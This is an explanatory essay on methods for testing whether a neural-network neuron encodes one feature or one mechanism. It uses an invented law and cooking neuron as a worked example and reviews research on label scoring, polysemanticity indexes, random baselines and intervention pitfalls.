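Researchers often rely on one kind of evidence about a neuron, such as how well a label predicts its activations or what happens when they remove the neuron. A neuron can pass any one of these tests and fail the others, because the claim that it picks out one feature is about its inputs, while the claim that it picks out one mechanism is about its causes and effects. A full test therefore needs several steps, and it helps to know in advance which claim each step could refute.

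### A test in seven steps

1. Fix the checkpoint, the pole, the value to record and the cut-off above which the neuron counts as firing. This can refute only the assumption that two findings are about the same unit, but without it the other steps can't refute anything.
2. Write down the proposed feature, and what would count as a second feature, before looking at the test data. Otherwise one can stretch the label to cover each exception.
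3. Sample the neuron's whole range of activation, including texts where it is silent. This can refute a label that fits only the strongest examples. Rare strong activations will need oversampling, so one has to weight the results back to their natural frequencies.
4. Predict the neuron's activations on new texts, some of them deliberately awkward. This can refute a label that is too broad or too narrow. AISafety.info gives the example of a neuron that supposedly responds to cats and cars because both are sleek. Snakes and ferrets should then activate it too.
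5. Look for separate clusters among the inputs that activate the neuron. This can refute the claim that they are all alike, but two clusters may still share a feature.
6. Change the neuron's activation within each cluster separately. This can refute the claim that the model uses the neuron for that kind of input.
7. Check whether the same earlier neurons drive the activations in each cluster, and whether the same later neurons respond. This can refute the one-mechanism claim.

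Step 3 also matters because different ranges of a single neuron's activation may correspond to different concepts, which a test that divides activations only into "firing" and "silent" would miss. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider et al. (2026) found that changing a neuron only within the range they linked to one concept did much less damage to other concepts than masking the whole neuron.

### An invented neuron for law and cooking

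As a hypothetical example, suppose we run 100,000 short contexts through a model, mostly from news articles, with some from legal documents and recipes. The neuron we are studying fires in 1,000 of them, and the 20 contexts where it fires most strongly are all about law, so we propose the label "law".

| | neuron fires | neuron is silent | total |
|---|---|---|---|
| law | 620 | 180 | 800 |
| cooking | 380 | 120 | 500 |
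| everything else | 0 | 98,700 | 98,700 |

Precision is the share of contexts fitting the label in which the neuron fires, here 620 / 800, or 77.5%. Recall is the share of the neuron's firings that fit the label, here 620 / 1,000, or 62%. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) ≈ 0.69

The top 20 examples were misleading but still informative. If the neuron's activation strength were unrelated to topic, the chance that all 20 would be about law would be 0.62²⁰, or about 1 in 14,000. So the neuron probably responds more strongly to law than to cooking.

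The label "law or cooking" has a precision of 77%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.87. That is a better prediction, but it doesn't settle how many features there are. There are at least three possibilities:

- The neuron responds to one broader feature, such as instructions about what someone must do. Statutes and recipes are both full of them.
- It responds to law and cooking as two separate features.
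- It responds to law, and the cooking activations are noise that the model doesn't use.

Under the third possibility, the neuron could respond to recipes by accident, for instance because a few of its input weights never settled at zero, and the response would not affect later layers. Random noise can't explain the response. Cooking makes up about 0.5% of the contexts that aren't about law, so only about two of 380 random firings would be about cooking.

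More texts of the same kind would not help much in choosing between these possibilities, because almost all the instructions in this collection are about law or cooking. We need texts that separate instructions from these topics, such as board-game rules and restaurant reviews without instructions.

| further test | one broader feature (instructions) | two features | law plus noise |
|---|---|---|---|
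| board-game rules and furniture manuals | fires | silent | silent |
| courtroom reports without instructions | mostly silent | fires | fires |
| restaurant reviews without instructions | mostly silent | fires | silent, or fires weakly |
| earlier neurons behind the activations | largely the same for law and cooking | different for law and cooking | no consistent source for cooking |
| removing the activation in recipes | worsens predictions in the same way as in statutes | worsens predictions in a different way | hardly changes predictions |

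If the neuron fired on board-game rules but not on restaurant reviews, we should drop both topics from the label. We should then also recheck the 180 legal contexts where it didn't fire. If the broader label is right, most of these should describe the law without telling anyone what to do. We would then have to test the broader label on fresh contexts, since we used the old ones to find it.

Tests of a neuron's inputs and outputs may give different results. For example, different earlier neurons might activate the neuron in statutes than in recipes, while its output makes "until" and "unless" more likely in both. The neuron would then have two input roles and one output role, and one should report both findings instead of a single count.

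### How accurate were the best labels of 2023?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using the labels GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 labels at random from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8. They treated each label as a prediction that its neuron fires on every text that fits the label and on no other text.

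To check whether the neuron fires on everything that fits its label, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases the label covers and put each into a sentence. To check whether it fires on anything else, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand and removed ambiguous ones.

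The labels had an average precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56, so they did worse than "law" in the invented example. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the real labels contained information, but they were far from complete. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

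Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. This may understate the labels' recall, because every faint activation a label doesn't cover counts as a miss, even if the model doesn't use that activation. But the same rule makes the low precision stronger evidence against the labels, because more than a third of the strings that fitted them did not produce even a faint positive activation.

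A label can have a high simulation score but low precision because the simulation test rarely includes the cases that would expose the error. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation test used five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random excerpts does is about 0.5%. Huang and colleagues instead take their test strings from the label itself, so about half would contain "2001", and the label's precision would be about 50%.

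Among the 300 labels, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. This is partly because all 300 were selected for high scores, which left little variation. Still, a label that scored 0.9 was no more reliable than one that scored 0.8.

### Does the model use what the label describes?

Huang and colleagues also tested causal claims with a method called an interchange intervention. For example, the researchers run the model on "The year after 2023 is" but replace one neuron's activation with the value it has on "The year after 2000 is". If this neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001 instead of 2024.

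They ran such tests for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover 27% of all the labels. Besides single neurons, they swapped three kinds of groups: neurons with the most confident labels for the concept, random neurons, and neurons whose activations best tracked the relevant words.

The groups with the right labels changed the model's answers about as often as the random groups did. Numbers were the only exception. The neurons whose activations tracked the words had a far larger effect, and in the first layer the best 20% of them accounted for 80% of the whole layer's effect. So the layer contained neurons that mattered for these tasks, but the labels were a poor way to find them.

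Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. This doesn't hold for every model, since Arora and colleagues later switched Llama's answer from a state's capital to the state by changing one neuron. The year test is also very strict. A neuron that only detects that a year is present will have similar activations on 2000 and 2023, so swapping them should do nothing, even if "years" is the right label. It makes more sense to swap that neuron's activations on a year and another word, such as "college", which the method also allows.

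Most later work doesn't test causal effects. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists ten studies that score labels by simulation and only three that check them by changing activations. They conclude that the field needs more rigorous causal evaluation.

### Which scores detect a wrong label?

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the scores themselves by damaging correct labels. They made a label too narrow by deleting half of its examples at random, or too broad by adding random examples until it had twice as many. A useful score should fall in both cases.

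Only five of the 18 scores did so reliably: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (the number of contexts in both the label and the firings, divided by the number in either), and the area under the precision-recall curve. For the invented neuron, F1 falls from 0.69 to about 0.44 if we delete half of the 800 legal contexts, and to about 0.48 if we instead add 800 random contexts from the rest of the sample. Accuracy, the share of all contexts that the label classifies correctly, only falls from 99.4% to 98.6% when we add the random contexts. Even a label that never predicts firing would have an accuracy of 99%, because the neuron is silent on 99% of the contexts.

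Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample but fails when half of the sample consists of the neuron's strongest activations, as in the 2023 simulations. In that sample, making the labels too broad lowered the score for only about 60% of neurons, compared with more than 99% in the uniform sample. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels that had done well in simulation. Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, because a score can detect random damage and still miss subtler errors.

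Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, use four scores, so that a failure also shows what went wrong:

- Clarity is high if texts written to fit the label activate the neuron.
- Responsiveness is high if natural texts that fit the label activate it more than texts that don't.
- Purity is high if its strong activations occur only on texts that fit.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the activation makes the model write more about the concept.

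One of their units was labeled "belt" but responds to the expression "under someone's belt". Most texts that strongly activate it mention a belt, so its purity is high. But new sentences about leather belts won't activate it, so its clarity is low. The label "law" in the invented example has the opposite problem. New legal texts would activate the neuron, but the cooking contexts would lower its purity.

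Puri and colleagues applied this to existing labels for 1,000 neurons in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They compared the 10% of neurons with the best simulation scores to the full set. The top group was only slightly better on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. Simulation score is therefore a bad way to find neurons with one feature.

### Labels that nothing could refute

These scores are useful only if it is clear which texts a label covers. More than 30% of the 2023 labels contain the phrase "related to". One label is "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta, mozzarella and Italian restaurants. One could therefore defend the label whether or not the neuron fires on mozzarella. Similarly, the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether a question mark should activate the neuron.

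Huang and colleagues suggest writing labels in a formal language, such as a programming language, instead of English. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) applies this idea with a structured language and evaluates the labels with the four scores from *FADE*. A structured label is easier to refute because it must specify certain patterns. This should work well for a neuron that fires on particular words, and less well for one that fires on something like "instructions", where someone still has to judge each text.

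A description that lists several meanings can be as hard to refute as a vague phrase. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a judge model compares two descriptions of a neuron on a text that strongly activates it. Under its instructions, a description should win if at least one of its themes fits, and the judge should not penalise it for the others. This is reasonable for a polysemantic neuron, since no single text will show all of its meanings. But under this rule, adding themes can only help, so a description that listed a hundred topics would do very well. The comparison therefore needs a second test on texts that don't activate the neuron.

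### The Polysemanticity Index

One could also measure whether a neuron's inputs fall into distinct groups without using a label. Gupta and Kumar (2025) do this for ResNet-50, an image classifier, in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*. For each neuron, they collect the 50 image patches that activate it most. They turn each patch into a vector using CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, and then use an algorithm to sort the vectors into two to five clusters.

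The index has three components. S measures how well the clusters are separated. If a patch has an average distance a from the others in its own cluster and b from those in the nearest other cluster, its separation is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, this is 0.6. S is the average over all patches.

Q measures how well the clusters match the image categories in the dataset. It is 1 if a patch's cluster determines its category and vice versa, and 0 if the two are unrelated.

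D measures how clearly one can name each cluster. Gupta and Kumar compare each cluster's average vector with 1,602 short texts and subtract the second-best similarity from the best. If the best text has a similarity of 0.31 and the next 0.27, the gap is 0.04. D is the average gap over the clusters. A cluster with a clear meaning can still have a small gap if its two best texts are near-synonyms.

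Even random data can produce apparent clusters, so Gupta and Kumar compare each component with its value on randomised data, which they call a null. They calculate z, the number of standard deviations by which the real value exceeds the null's average, and convert it to a number between 0 and 1 with 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A value equal to the null's average becomes 0.5, and a value two standard deviations above it becomes 0.88. The index is the product of the three results, so it is about 0.125 for a neuron at the null's average on all three components and about 0.68 for a neuron two standard deviations above it on all three.

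The index separated real neurons from randomised data with a score of 0.987 in layer4, the network's last stage, and 0.940 in layer3, the stage before it. Guessing gives a score of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Neurons in layer4 also tended to have a higher index than those in layer3. In layer4, channel 1680's patches are split about evenly between column-like structures and foliage. Channel 1721, which responds to dog faces in all its patches, has a lower index.

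However, the null for S has a serious problem. Gupta and Kumar say they randomise the patches by rotating all of their vectors together. A rotation leaves every distance unchanged, so a, b and S stay the same, apart from any slight differences in the clusters the algorithm finds from run to run. S should therefore separate real neurons from the null no better than chance. Yet they report that S alone separates them perfectly in layer4. Either they did something other than what they describe, or the result has another cause. The null for Q doesn't have this problem, because they shuffle which patch belongs to which cluster, which destroys the link to the categories.

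Even with a sound null, a score of 0.987 would not show that the index can tell neurons with two features from neurons with one. The score comes from comparing real neurons with randomised data, and a neuron with one feature, such as dog faces, would also differ from randomised data if its patches split neatly into two breeds.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by changing images. They replaced the patch that most activated each neuron with another patch from the same cluster, and activation rose by an average of 0.15 relative to the neuron's usual range. Activation fell when the new patch came from an unrelated neuron, and hardly changed when they put the new patch elsewhere in the image. These controls show that the effect depends on the patch's content and location.

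But the activation also fell when the new patch came from the neuron's other cluster. This is odd, because a neuron with two features should respond to both, and those patches are also among the 50 that activate it most. Perhaps foliage activates the neuron only in a suitable scene, and not when pasted between columns. The experiment can't distinguish this from the possibility that one cluster matters much less than the other.

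The index is also too unstable to classify individual neurons. When Gupta and Kumar used 40 patches instead of 50, the new ranking of neurons had a correlation of only about 0.42 with the original. When they replaced CLIP's text encoder, the new D scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the original scores. They recommend looking at the three components separately, and acknowledge that using only the top patches can miss features that appear at moderate activation.

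### Clusters that come from the embedding model

The index also depends on how CLIP distinguishes the patches, which isn't necessarily how the neuron does, and no null can fix this. If 4e:55 detects a V shape, its patches would still show cats and cars. CLIP would put them in separate clusters, the clusters would match different image categories, and each would have a clear name. The neuron could therefore score highly on all three components whether or not the V shape explains its response.

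Methods for language models have the same weakness. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) uses a separate embedding model to turn 1,000 excerpts of up to 512 tokens each into vectors, then sorts them into five clusters. Statutes and recipes differ in nearly all their words, so they would probably end up in different clusters even if the neuron responded only to the instructions in both.

In NeuronScope, Liu and colleagues cluster the separate conditions in a written explanation instead of excerpts, but they still use an embedding model to measure how similar the conditions are. They found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 groups per neuron in the four layers they studied in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Llama's neurons may have more meanings, but the language model that writes the explanations might also have listed more conditions for them, and a different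 embedding model might have merged more of the groups. Running the method on neurons known to have one feature would show how many groups it finds in such cases.

*SPICE*, by Lee, Kwon and colleagues, chooses the number of clusters separately for each neuron in an image model instead of using a preset number. More importantly, it examines whether different computational pathways lead to the clusters. PURE also uses pathways, clustering inputs by which earlier neurons drive the activation. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* works from the neuron's weights instead of clustering texts. If the groups found from pathways or weights agree with the clusters from an embedding model, those clusters are much less likely to be artifacts of the embedding model.

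### What would a random network score?

A test result means little without a baseline from a case where there is nothing to find. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) show that a good score can be misleading. They replaced the trained weights of Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They then trained sparse autoencoders on both the original and the randomised models, and used Llama 3.1 70B to label a sample of the autoencoders' dictionary entries.

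To score a label, they showed a language model text with certain tokens marked and asked whether those tokens activate the entry. In many settings, entries from randomised models scored about as well as those from trained ones. The scores were most similar in the larger models, while in the smallest, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower.

A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns the same word into a similar vector each time. A dictionary can therefore have an entry that fires on the word "pizza", and the label "pizza" will be correct. As a control, Heap and colleagues used the trained model but gave each token a new random input vector every time it appeared. The same word then no longer had a consistent input vector, and the scores fell to near chance.

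Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and randomised models when they measured how many different tokens activate each entry. In the trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represent more abstract things. In the randomised models, most entries responded to only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. So a trained model's labels may describe something learned, but a high average score isn't evidence that they do.

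Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomised parts of the dictionary instead. In one version, each entry's direction had to stay close to its random starting point (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8). These restricted dictionaries scored close to ordinary ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well labels fit, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's answers.

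These dictionaries were not completely random, though. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, which leaves room to learn something useful. Their experiment with artificial data is clearer because the true features are known. They built vectors from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four kinds of dictionary on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, largely the most common ones.

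Both studies are about dictionary entries, but anyone testing a neuron can use similar baselines. The right one depends on the claim:

- To show that training produced the neuron's selectivity, compare it with the neurons of the same model with random weights.
- To show that a label describes this neuron in particular, give the label to other neurons.
- To show that the neuron is a better unit than an arbitrary direction, compare it with random mixtures of neurons from its layer.

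The baseline also has to go through the same procedure as the neuron. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* reports the best score among each neuron's five descriptions. For GPT-2 XL, this best score averaged 0.85, on a scale where a single guess would give 0.5. When the descriptions were taken from other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The method therefore beats chance by 0.20 rather than 0.35.

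### When an intervention misleads

Interventions avoid some of these problems because they test what the model does with the activation, but they can create effects that never occur in normal use. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 0 and 6 on ordinary text, and the model starts writing about law when we set it to 60. That moves the running vector ten times further than the neuron ever does on ordinary text, so the result shows what the output direction can do but doesn't establish what the neuron normally does.

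The faithfulness score in *FADE* is open to this objection. Puri and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by several factors, some of them negative, and keep the factor that makes the model write most about the concept. Including negative factors avoids assuming which pole carries the concept. But a negative factor also turns one pole into the other, so an effect of the negative pole may be credited to the positive one. Keeping the best of several attempts also favours lucky results. If a concept appears in 5% of continuations whatever the factor, the best of several small samples might still show 9%.

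Removing an activation can also take a neuron outside its normal range. Zero is an ordinary value for a neuron that is usually inactive, but not for one that always stays between 2 and 6. The neuron's average may be no better if its values cluster at two extremes and rarely fall near the middle. The interchange interventions of Huang and colleagues use only values that the neuron actually takes. The combination of activations may still be unnatural, for example if one neuron's value comes from a statute and all the others come from a recipe. It is therefore best to start with swaps between similar texts, such as two recipes where only one activates the neuron.

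A neuron can have a function even if removing it changes nothing. Removing L14:11888 from the "an" group has almost no effect, although the neuron can restore most of the behaviour by itself. If removing the invented neuron left the model's predictions in recipes unchanged, the cooking activations could be noise, or other neurons could be doing the same job.

To test whether other neurons are covering for a removed neuron, one can look for likely stand-ins, which are neurons that are active in the same recipes and push the running vector in a similar direction. If removing the stand-ins alone does little, but removing them together with the original neuron makes the predictions much worse, the original neuron was contributing. The test also needs a control in which one removes the stand-ins together with a random neuron of similar activation, because removing enough neurons of any kind eventually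 makes the predictions worse.
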